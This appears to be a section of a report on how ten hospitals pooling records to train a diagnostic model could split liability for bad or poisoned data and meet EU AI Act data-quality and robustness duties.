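Standard data licences tend to put the risk of bad data on the recipient. The Linux Foundation's Community Data License Agreement, written for openly shared datasets, supplies data "as is" and without warranty. That is reasonable when recipients can inspect the data, but the ten hospitals can't. The supplier's certificate that the NSA and its partners suggest covers only known compromises, so the hospitals would need to divide responsibility in more detail:

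| Situation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Honest mistake, reported promptly | Correct the data and share the cost of retraining |
| Mistake through neglect of agreed checks | Pay for retraining |
| Intrusion that the hospital reports | Pay for retraining up to a limit, and fix its security |
| Refusal to open existing records | Exclusion from later training |
| Deliberate poisoning | Loss of deposit, damages and exclusion |

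Treating prompt reports more lightly matters because the hospital that made a mistake is usually the first to notice it. If every mistake cost the hospital its deposit, its staff would have a reason not to report it.

Exclusion works best when contributors can use the model only through a service that answers questions, because the group can close Hospital 7's account. If Hospital 7 already has the model's weights, exclusion only denies it later versions. Hospitals cannot easily return under a new name, since the group can check licences and ownership. Individuals who contribute their own records can return more easily. A group that admits them could ask for a deposit from each new account and limit the influence of newcomers, though limiting their influence means ignoring good data from honest ones.

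### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider is broadly the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The ten hospitals would need to decide who takes that role. Contributing data does not by itself make a hospital the provider, so the provider could be liable for faults in data it has never seen.

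Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The provider's data management must also cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, as well as possible biases and gaps. Article 15 requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. A registered contributor is arguably not an unauthorised third party, but a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the article lists attacks on the training data without specifying who carries them out.

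These duties do not yet apply. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act itself lists, such as judging whether people are creditworthy. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues give this as their example of a case where banks need both secrecy and audits. The later date covers AI in products that already need safety approval, which would normally include a diagnostic model.

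Article 10 does not explicitly require the provider's own staff to read the records. A provider could use signatures from scanners and doctors to document the data's origin, and an attested cleaning program to document its preparation. It could show representativeness with signed statistics on age, sex and disease from inside the enclave. The error rate is harder to establish, but a panel of independent doctors, like the one suggested for the reference set, could estimate it. The Act's introductory recitals allow a provider to use outside firms that certify data governance and the integrity of datasets, and such a firm could run the panel and check the enclave's program. It is unclear whether an authority would accept this evidence.

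For Article 15, the provider could point to duplicate tests, limits on influence, and a tested plan for tracing and retraining. The words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement, but a system with no means of responding to poisoning after release would be hard to defend.

The Act also gives market surveillance authorities the right to full access to the training, validation and test data where they need it for their work, remotely if appropriate. The hospitals' agreement would have to allow this, for example by letting the authority inspect records through the enclave. If the hospitals delete the pooled data after training, the provider may have only hashes and statistics to show, so the contract should say who keeps the encrypted records and for how long.
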